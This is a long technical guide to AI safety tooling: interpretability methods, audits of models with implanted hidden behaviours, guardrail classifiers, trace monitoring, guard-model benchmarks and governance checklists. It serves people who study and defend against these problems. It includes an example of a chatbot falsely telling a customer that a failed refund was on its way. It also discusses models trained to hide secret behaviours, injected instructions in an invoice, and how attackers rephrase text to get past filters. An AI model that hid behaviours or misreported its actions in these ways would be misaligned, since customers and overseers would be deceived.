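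Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example of replacing activations with nnsight. Their three lines of code set three neurons (single numbers inside an MLP) in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". The model then continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

pyvene supports the same kind of experiment but describes it in a configuration that users can share. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, explain that the changes can also include trainable parameters. The software can then learn which change to the activations produces a certain effect, so the user doesn't have to guess.

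The neuron may never reach a hand-picked value such as 10 in normal use, so the experiment may reveal more about a broken model than about a working one. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying values from another run of the same model.

### A worked example of activation patching

Suppose the engineer wants to find where a model identifies the state a US city is in. She writes a clean prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a corrupted one that replaces Dallas with Oakland. The right answer is Austin for the first prompt and Sacramento for the second.

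Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. The engineer subtracts Sacramento's score from Austin's. On the clean prompt the gap is 3.0, so the model assigns Austin about 20 times the probability of Sacramento (e³ ≈ 20). On the corrupted prompt the gap is −1.0, so Sacramento is 2.7 times as likely as Austin.

She then runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces the activation of one component with the activation it had on the clean prompt. Everything else starts out as before. The gap is now 2.0, and the share of the effect that the patch has restored is

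(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

This is causal evidence because the engineer changed one activation, and the model then ranked Austin above Sacramento instead of below it. That activation must carry information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later parts of the model must use it.

The component may only pass on what an earlier component computed, so this result doesn't show that it works out the state itself. In the extreme case, copying the last layer's whole output at the final token always restores 100%, because the model computes its answer directly from that output.

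Several components can carry the same information, so a score of 75% for one doesn't mean that the rest of the model contributes 25%. Another component might restore 60% by itself. The engineer can check for this by reversing the patch, copying the component's corrupted activation into the clean run. If the gap only falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the model has lost 10% of the effect and evidently has another way to produce "Austin". The component is then sufficient for most of the effect but hardly necessary.

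The result also depends on the choice of prompts. The answer to both prompts here is a capital, so a component that recognises questions about capitals would restore close to nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. A single pair of cities may also be unusual, so a convincing study would repeat the test with dozens of pairs and report how much the share varies.

### Splitting activations into features

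Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what it represents. Looking at single neurons seldom helps, because most respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the original from that list. If x is the activation, the reconstruction is

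x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active (most versions also add a constant). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Because the penalty applies even to weak features, training tends to switch off features that contribute little.

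Suppose one reconstruction of an activation has an error of 0.5 and feature strengths totalling 6, while another has an error of 0.2 and strengths totalling 10. Training minimises the error plus λ times the total strength. With λ at 0.1, the results are 1.1 and 1.2, so training favours the first reconstruction. With λ at 0.05, they are 0.8 and 0.7, so it favours the second, more accurate one. The features therefore depend partly on the researcher's settings. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead fix how many features may be active at once.

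In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each had 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time, and took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Many users don't need to train their own, because SAELens, an MIT-licensed library that can train autoencoders, can also load published ones, such as those in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, in a few lines of code.

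The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. Neuronpedia publishes the results for many models, and its users can search more than 50 million features by description or by entering their own text. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, users need no setup or GPU to try steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to see how the model's output changes.

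The broadband company's engineer could enter the question about the router into Neuronpedia and look for features labelled as violence or refusal. This only works if Neuronpedia has the company's model. If the company has fine-tuned the model on its own support calls, the published features may no longer fit it well. A label is also only a hypothesis, because a feature that responds most strongly to threats may respond weakly to many other things.

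### Tracing how features lead to an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which ones led to the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, which connects the features in an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the input tokens through the features to the likely next tokens. The tool uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. This lets them approximate what the MLP does, while an autoencoder only describes what an activation contains.

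Each connection in the graph has a weight, the direct effect of one feature on another. To calculate these weights exactly, the software holds the model's attention patterns fixed. It then removes the weaker connections, and the user labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B and found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They tested this reading by multiplying the activations of the Texas features by −4 and setting California features to 10 times their usual strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate representation of the state. Such strong changes don't show how much the model normally relies on that representation, and patching is better suited to measuring that.

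Another of their tests shows that an intervention can have side effects. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", the model normally continued in Spanish about basketball in the NBA. When the researchers suppressed the features for Spanish, it switched to English as expected, but it also incorrectly wrote that he played for the Boston Celtics.

Anthropic says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Each one explains the choice of one token for one prompt, and nobody has yet found a good way to combine many graphs into an account of a whole task. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph often doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. The graphs also contain error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. If much of the effect on the answer passes through these nodes, the readable part of the graph may leave out the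 real mechanism.

Refusals suit this method fairly well because they often begin with the same few words. The engineer could trace the first word of the refusal and see whether features for violence lead to it. If weakening those features makes the chatbot answer, the explanation passes a basic test. However, Hanna and colleagues point out that earlier work on refusals consists of case studies and that nobody had used circuits to study refusals systematically.

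### Choosing between the libraries

| Tool | Models supported | Fidelity to the original model | Memory | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | 48 architectures and about 9,000 language models at release | Runs the original; versions 1 and 2 ran a rewritten copy | That of the model | Python and a basic knowledge of how language models work |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch network | Runs the original | That of the model, or very little through NDIF | Python and PyTorch |
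| pyvene | PyTorch models | Runs the original | That of the model | Python and its configuration format |
| SAELens | Models with a published autoencoder, or with activations to train one on | Approximates activations | Model plus autoencoder | Python; much more expertise for training |
| Neuronpedia | Those it hosts | Depends on the features it displays | None for the user | None for browsing; some to interpret the results |
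| circuit-tracer | Those with transcoders, tested up to 14 billion parameters | Approximates MLPs and marks the errors | 15 GB for Gemma-2-2B, up to 40 GB for larger models | Python, or none through Neuronpedia; patience for labelling |

The main reason to avoid TransformerLens used to be the risk that its version of a model wouldn't match the original. Its developers rewrote each type of model to fit one common design, which could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 instead attaches a common interface to the original Hugging Face model (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). When released in April 2026, this interface couldn't yet spread a model over several GPUs, so nnsight was a better choice for very large models.

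The change can also affect old results. Earlier versions of TransformerLens simplified a model's weights by default, which altered its activations but not its predictions. The library now keeps the original weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode. An autoencoder or steering direction made under one setting may work badly under the other, so a published experiment should state the version and mode.

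Speed hardly matters when choosing between these libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and a smaller library called baukit on Llama-3.1-8B, and a patching run took about a third of a second in each. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 5 or 6, probably because it converted the weights first. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens no longer converts the weights by default, so that gap may have closed.

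### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple methods?

A good test of these methods is whether they help with a task that people could otherwise do more cheaply. One such task is detecting a concept in a model's activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Training one takes little time and needs no features. (Companies can also run probes on live systems as filters.)

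Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on raw activations with probes on autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, mostly with the model Gemma-2-9B. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To make the comparison fair, they used validation data to choose the best of several methods, and checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on separate test data.

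With plenty of balanced training data, the autoencoder probes made the average result slightly worse. The researchers had expected that, so they tried harder conditions, including as few as two training examples, very unequal classes and up to half the labels flipped at random. The autoencoder probes didn't improve the average in any of these. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, they often did worse than ordinary probes.

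One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The autoencoder had a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms", but the probe still performed poorly on the altered test data. Using only that feature instead of the eight most relevant ones raised the AUC by just 0.024. An apparently perfect label therefore did not guarantee that the feature would work in new conditions.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried autoencoders on tasks where readable features should help, such as finding mislabelled data. The features helped them find problems, but so did improved versions of the simple methods. The team doesn't rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks, and cites a few earlier successes, including one in which researchers used features to remove bias from a classifier.

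Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the features correspond to anything the model uses. Since nobody knows a real model's true features, they created artificial activations from 3,200 known ones, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

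On real models, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, on how well descriptions of features predicted when those features would be active. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on edits such as making a model place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French.

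"Close to random" overstates how random the directions were, because each could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves room for real learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder captured 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and another scored about 0.6 on the editing test instead of 0.73, so training clearly achieves something. But fixed random directions did as well as trained ones in one comparison of how well they detected concepts, presumably because some of the 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders.

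### Finding hidden behaviour

Most safety teams care more about discovering whether a model has a secret loyalty or flatters its users than about recovering true features. The strongest argument for interpretability is that a model's activations may reveal such behaviour even when the model hides it in conversation. They could also reveal when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

AuditBench, the set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, can be used to test this argument directly. Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5 chat with each model and use one extra tool. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

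| What the agent had | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many automatically written answer openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and many automatically written texts to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools didn't examine activations. In the method in the last row, another model writes many document openings, and the target continues them without the usual markers that make it act as a chat assistant. This requires more control over the input than most chat services offer, so open weights can be useful even to someone who doesn't examine activations.

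Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviours with either documents describing them or example conversations, then trained the models not to confess. On the document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, the five activation-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The better results came from steering the model towards confession and from activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words.

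Some of these failures may be due to the agent rather than the tools. The researchers found that tools could produce relevant evidence without helping, because the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or didn't turn it into a correct guess. A stronger model or an experienced researcher might do better. Results on the document-trained models may also overstate how well the activation-based tools work, since earlier work had shown that simple methods can expose the training documents of some such models. A behaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training could be harder to find.

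Supporters can reasonably reply that an investigator only needs leads. If a feature suggests that a model favours one country, the investigator can write prompts to check, and a false lead wastes an afternoon. By that standard, a tool that works on some models and fails on others is still useful, especially if it finds behaviours that prompting misses.

Certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour is much harder. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have one, and an audit finds 58% of these and never raises a false alarm. It would pass 942 models, of which 42, or 4.5%, would have a hidden behaviour. That is lower than the original 10% but too high for a reliable certificate, even with the best tool in the study. The assumption of no false alarms is also untested, because every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour and the agent always has to guess.

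Dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may depend on rare features, which the autoencoders missed in the experiment with artificial data. Real activations may differ, but until someone shows that they do, failing to find a suspicious feature is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The broadband company's problem with the router is much easier. Its engineer should start with the simplest test and ask the chatbot how to "stop" a frozen process. If it answers, the word "kill" is probably the trigger. The company can then add a line about technical vocabulary to the chatbot's instructions and rerun its support questions and saved attacks to check that the change hasn't broken anything. If rewording the question makes no difference, it might be worth spending an afternoon with circuit-tracer.

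## Watching and filtering a system in use

After launch, customers decide what the chatbot has to deal with, so the broadband company needs two kinds of software. Observability software records what the system does so that people can examine it later, while guardrails intervene during a request. People call both "monitoring", so a company can easily buy one and expect it to do the other's job. Some vendors of observability software divide recording further. FutureAGI's *Best LLM Monitoring Tools in 2026*, for example, uses "observability" for capturing the steps of each request and "monitoring" for watching trends and alerting someone when they go wrong.

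### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes that his line was down for two weeks and asks for £40 back. The application opens a trace and adds a span for each step, recording when the step started and ended, its input and its output.

| Step | Time | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail: a classifier reads the customer's message | 0.2 s | Passed |
| Model call | 1.1 s | The model asks for the customer's account |
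| Tool call: customer database | 0.1 s | Account details and a scanned letter |
| Guardrail: a classifier looks for instructions hidden in the letter | 0.2 s | Passed |
| Model call | 0.9 s | The model asks for a refund of £40 |
| Guardrail: code compares the amount with the £50 limit | Under 0.01 s | Passed |
| Tool call: refund service | 0.4 s | Error, no money paid |
| Model call | 1.3 s | "Your £40 is on its way" |
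| Guardrail: a classifier reads the reply | 0.2 s | Passed |

All four guardrails worked as intended, and the customer still got a false answer. The last classifier checks for abuse and other people's personal data, and a polite sentence about £40 contains neither. The trace shows the promise directly after the error, so anyone who reads the trace can spot the mistake, but only after the customer has read the reply.

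The three classifiers took 0.6 of the 4.4 seconds. The company could hide some of this delay by running the first check alongside the first model call and discarding the model's output if the message fails. The delay from the last check is harder to hide because that check needs the whole reply. A chatbot that displays its words as it writes them would show the start of a bad answer before the check finished.

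The refund limit is the most reliable of the four checks because it is a line of ordinary code that compares two numbers, and nothing a customer writes can change the result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats such deterministic controls as a separate layer of defence from monitoring and from the model's own robustness.

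### A common format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines standard formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI let one product read traces produced by another. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming the span (the record of a single operation) for a model call after the operation and the model, as in "chat gpt-oss-20b". *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for the steps of an agent.

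Both documents have the status "Development", and label names do change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes in each release. Version 1.37 replaced the label for the model's provider, "gen_ai.system", with "gen_ai.provider.name". An alert that still searched for the old label would find nothing, which looks the same as having no problems. Later versions added a span for retrieving documents, a field for reasoning tokens, and a standard way to attach evaluation results to a trace. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August. The broadband company can still use them, but after each update it should test each alert with a request that ought to trigger it.

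### Storing and scoring traces

Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and MLflow all collect traces and let users search and score them. Langfuse and Phoenix were designed for applications built on language models. MLflow began as software for tracking machine-learning experiments, so it suits a team that already keeps its experiments there. All three can run on a company's own servers.

Scoring can happen hours after the conversation, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The company could search real customers' traces for false promises after failed refunds, as it did with the test transcripts.

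Keeping every trace can be expensive, so many teams keep a sample, but a random sample is bad at catching rare events. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a 1% sample contains one harmful request on average. Deciding after each request has finished works better, because the team can then keep every trace that includes an error, a refund or a guardrail alarm. The company should also keep a small random sample and store it separately, because the selected traces alone would make the chatbot look much worse than it is.

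Traces are also a privacy problem. The one in the table contains a customer's account details and a letter, and more employees may be able to open the trace viewer than the customer database. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list logs and telemetry among the places where private data can leak, and insiders with access to logs among the attackers. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording message text optional. A company that records only timings, tool names and error codes avoids most of the risk, but it would never find out that the chatbot promised the £40. A reasonable compromise is to store text only for the selected traces, remove names and account numbers first, and delete the rest after a few weeks. Automatic removal will miss some details, so access to the traces should still be limited.

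### Classifiers and the frameworks that arrange them

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their developers chose the categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and these don't include a £500 refund. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guard models, lists Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as not supporting user-defined risk categories.

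OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that label content under a policy the user supplies. The broadband company could write, "Flag any reply that promises a refund of more than £50 or reveals another customer's details." Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the any-guardrail library gives the model this policy as its standing instructions. The model then reasons about the text and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The company can change the rule by editing a sentence instead of training a new classifier.

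This flexibility makes the models slower and sometimes less accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where good labels matter more than speed. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger safeguard model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a bigger model.

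Reading the model's reasoning helps developers find a badly worded policy, but the reasoning does not prove that the label is right. OpenAI's full report lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the problems observed.

A policy against false promises would not have been enough by itself in the £40 conversation, because a classifier that receives only the reply cannot detect that the refund failed. The application would also have to send it the refund service's error. Guardrail frameworks handle this kind of arrangement.

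NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a company specify which checks run on the customer's message, on retrieved documents, on tool calls and on the reply. With Guardrails AI, a company combines small checks called validators and chooses what happens when one fails, such as blocking the reply or asking the model to try again. Meta's LlamaFirewall is for agents. Its Prompt Guard 2 classifier looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, a second component scans code the agent writes, and a third checks the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. Using any of these frameworks does not improve the accuracy of the classifiers it runs.

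| Tool | Job | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Langfuse | Recording | MIT for most of the code, commercial for some enterprise features |
| Arize Phoenix | Recording | Elastic License 2.0, not open source |
| MLflow | Recording | Apache-2.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifier | Llama 4 Community License, not open source |
| ShieldGemma | Classifier | Gemma Terms of Use, not open source |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Classifier | Apache-2.0 |
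| gpt-oss-safeguard | Classifier that reads a policy | Apache-2.0, plus OpenAI's usage policy |
| NeMo Guardrails | Framework | Apache-2.0 |
| Guardrails AI | Framework | Apache-2.0; validators can have their own terms |
| LlamaFirewall | Framework | MIT for the code, Meta's licence for Prompt Guard 2 |

The broadband company could use any of these tools inside its own business. Phoenix's licence forbids offering the software to others as a hosted service. Meta and Google prohibit certain uses of their models, and Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Terms can differ between versions of the same tool, so the company should read the licence for the release it installs.

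### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful messages and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged messages are harmful.

With the letters used earlier for scorers, where t is the share of messages that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter finds and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

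precision = s × t / (s × t + f × (1 − t))

When t is this small, raising s hardly helps. A filter that caught every harmful message would add ten true alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless messages.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the filter blocks messages automatically, a customer who sends 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked, assuming the errors are independent. If the alarms go to staff who need 30 seconds for each, reading them takes 84 hours every day.

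A second stage can help a lot. The service passes only the 10,089 flagged messages to a slower and better model, which takes far less computation than running that model on all one million messages.

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage keeps 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones | 81 | 500 | 14% |
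| Second stage keeps 90% of true alarms and 30% of false ones | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

In the middle row, staff could read everything in about five hours, but the service misses 19 harmful messages instead of 10. The last row shows what might happen if both stages tend to make the same mistakes, which is quite likely if their developers trained them on similar data. Both will misclassify a question about killing a frozen process, for example. A second-stage error rate measured on ordinary messages is therefore too low, because this stage receives only messages that a classifier has already misclassified.

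Another option is to count alarms per customer. Suppose the 100 harmful messages come from five accounts that send 20 each, while 100,000 ordinary customers send about ten each. If staff look only at accounts with three or more alarms in a day, they will almost certainly see all five attackers, along with about 11 ordinary customers. The estimate of 11 again assumes independent errors, which would not hold for a network engineer who repeatedly sets off false alarms by writing about killing processes all day. The method also misses an attacker who needs only one message.

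A company can find false alarms by reviewing the flagged messages, but the ten harmful messages that the filter misses are among 989,911 unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 of those has about a 10% chance of containing even one of the ten. When harm is this rare, a company can't realistically learn the filter's detection rate from live traffic. It has to send known attacks through the filter, such as the ones it saved from red-teaming.

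### An independent comparison of filters

Most published comparisons of guardrails come from people who have a guardrail to promote. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers for *BELLS-O*. The systems included general-purpose models that the researchers simply asked whether a text was harmful.

The researchers tested the systems on customers' messages using 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. About a third of the harmful requests were machine-written, and the rest came from the researchers or existing datasets. The test on replies used 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless question-and-answer pairs. They ran each test five times. The table shows some of the open-weight systems.

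| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | 90.2% | 0.0% |
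| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | 18.0% | 0.0% |

On this evidence, a team that wants a ready-made filter should try Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, or Granite Guardian before the better-known Llama Guard. However, Qwen3Guard's figures depend on how its "controversial" label is treated. Waibl and colleagues counted that label as harmful, and when it wasn't counted, the model caught only 82.3% of the harmful requests.

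A filter with a zero in the table may still raise many false alarms in use. Waibl and colleagues point out that no false alarms in 300 harmless requests is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean about 13,000 false alarms a day in the example above. To show that a filter flags fewer than 0.01% of harmless messages, a team would need to test it on about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

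The harmless requests were also unmistakably harmless, and real messages are often less clear. *Exstill* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of another set of harmless items. The paper's own competing guard flagged 9.8%, so the test may favor it. Even so, a rate that can go from under 1% to over 17% with a change of test set is a poor guide to how often a guard would wrongly flag messages from the broadband company's customers.

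Detection rates are just as unstable. ShieldGemma-2B caught 18% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) it blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. Part of the difference may be because the medical study measured the guard and the chatbot together.

The delays are not strictly comparable either. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma on their own rented hardware, while the times for the other three systems include sending data over the internet. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a single guard model took 14.3 or 32.75 milliseconds depending on how the researchers served it. Cost varies even more. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it handled them one at a time, and 0.4 cents in large batches. A million messages a day would therefore cost $129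 a day one at a time or $4 in large batches, although each message in a batch has to wait for the others.

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b returned no usable verdict on about 9 of the 1,400 requests, and the smaller general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b returned none on 276. The published rates exclude these requests. A live system has to handle every message, so the broadband company has to decide in advance whether to let through a message that gets no verdict.

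The researchers also found a flaw in their own test. A small Mistral model, ministral-3b, scored about 97% in the first run, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written the artificial requests, so the researchers suspected that ministral-3b was recognising the style of a related model. After they had a third model rephrase those requests, ministral-3b's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

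CeSIA, the French AI safety centre where one of the three researchers works, has released *BELLS-O*, the software behind the comparison. It lets users run about 30 guardrails through a single interface. The broadband company could run it on a few thousand real customer messages, including Polish ones, because the BELLS-O datasets for ordinary requests and replies are almost entirely in English.

### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

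Filters do worse when someone disguises a request. Waibl and colleagues tested five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections on about 19,000 prompts, most of them harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreaks. The most sensitive detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of harmless ones wrapped the same way. General-purpose models balanced detection and false alarms better. GPT-5.2, for example, caught about 90% of the harmful requests and flagged about 16% of the harmless ones.

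Whether those false alarms matter depends on the product. Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question inside a jailbreak as harmless. Few honest customers would phrase a billing question to a support chatbot as an order from a power-grid engineer, so the broadband company might accept blocking all such prompts, but a fiction-writing site could not.

The result was the opposite for prompt injection, the problem with the invoice. PIGuard, a small open detector, caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, while the best general-purpose model caught 69.2% of the attacks. This comparison is a little unfair to the general-purpose models, because the researchers had asked them to look for harm instead of hidden instructions. The larger version of LlamaFirewall's Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58%.

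All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and BELLS-O doesn't include attackers who adjust to what the filter blocks or spread a request over several messages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe how attackers get past guard models by changing the form of a text while keeping its meaning. In BELLS-O, one well-known disguise got more than half of the harmful requests past 17 of the 19 systems tested. Detection rates against a determined attacker will therefore be lower than the published ones, and nobody can say by how much without testing. The company can at least limit how many attempts each account gets.

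BELLS-O doesn't cover agents either. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters around agents that act in a physical environment, and found that the position of a filter matters. Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived, but 18.4% when it checked the agent's plan. The agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks with no guardrail, 59.2% with Llama Guard checking what it perceived, and 45.2% with another guardrail, EMBGuard, checking its plans from text alone. The slowest guardrail made the agent take about 20 times as long.

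### When the model's reasoning is hidden

Many companies use a model from a provider that hides the model's reasoning or returns only a summary. The trace then shows that the model received the refund service's error and promised the refund anyway, but not whether it misread the error or understood it and lied. OpenTelemetry's new field can record how many reasoning tokens the model used, which shows at most that it reasoned for a long time.

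Guardrails also have less to check if the provider withholds an agent's reasoning, and the part of LlamaFirewall that reads this reasoning has little to work with. If an agent decides to follow the instructions in a fraudulent invoice, a filter on the final reply will miss that decision until the agent acts on it. The provider may run its own filters on the hidden text, but its customers can't measure how well those filters work.

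If the company runs an open-weight model, it can read the model's reasoning and store it with the rest of the trace. It should treat this text as incomplete evidence, because a model can act on things that it never writes down. The company can see the model's actions with either kind of model. Whatever its reasoning, the chatbot can't send money without calling the refund service, so the company can check the amount, the account and the customer's identity at that point.

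## Documenting and checking: governance checklists and compliance tools

Governance tools are for recording who made a decision, what they were worried about and who may change it. A line of code that caps refunds at £50, for example, doesn't show any of this. The tools include lists of questions, standard documents, registers of systems and risks, and sets of tests linked to principles or laws.

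### Questions and decisions kept beside the code

Deon, from the data science firm DrivenData, adds an ethics checklist to a project. One command writes it to a new file in the repository or appends it to an existing analysis. The first question is whether the people in the data gave informed consent, and later ones cover storage, modelling and deployment. DrivenData's *Data ethics in the real world* pairs the questions with real cases, some of which went well and some badly.

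Many of the questions are meant for teams that collect data and train their own models. The broadband company did neither, but one of the deployment questions is a good fit: how will it respond if the system harms someone? The company needs an answer for the customer whose £40 never arrived, and running its tests would not have prompted anyone to write one.

DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* describes Deon's checklist as a starting point for discussion, not a replacement for it. Deon can't check whether the discussion happened. It offers a badge for a project's front page, but the badge is an image that looks the same even if every answer is blank.

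Teams can use Clarity earlier, before they have built anything. It leads engineers through a conversation about the problem, the possible solutions, the ways each could fail and the decisions they make. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced it in May 2026 alongside a testing tool for agents. Microsoft's Kumar describes Clarity's questions as "easy to skip when a team is excited about building something new" in Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* (2026).

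Clarity uses several AI "thinkers" to look for failures from different points of view, such as security and human factors, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026). It saves the results as text files in the project's repository, so reviewers can compare versions of a decision as they would versions of code. It can also prompt the team to revisit a document when a related decision changes.

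Suppose the broadband company's failure analysis assumes that a fraudster can take at most £50 per conversation. If a programmer later raises the limit to £200, a reminder to reread the analysis could be more useful than the original document. Models can also list many plausible failures and still miss the one that happens, and the engineers still have to decide which ones to work on.

### Model cards, parts lists and registers

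Documentation formats standardise what a team tells outsiders. A model card describes a model, and a datasheet describes a dataset, including where it came from, who collected it and what it leaves out. A datasheet for the company's 400 support questions would record that they all came from calls in English. Readers could then see that the 92% score was weak evidence about Polish customers.

An AI bill of materials is a parts list. For the chatbot, it would name the exact version of the model, the data used to fine-tune it, the guardrail classifiers and the software libraries. Two established formats for software parts lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. When somebody reports a flaw in a library, a company with 30 products can search its lists to find which products are affected. The search will miss any component that a supplier left off its list, and even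 a complete list doesn't show that the components work safely together.

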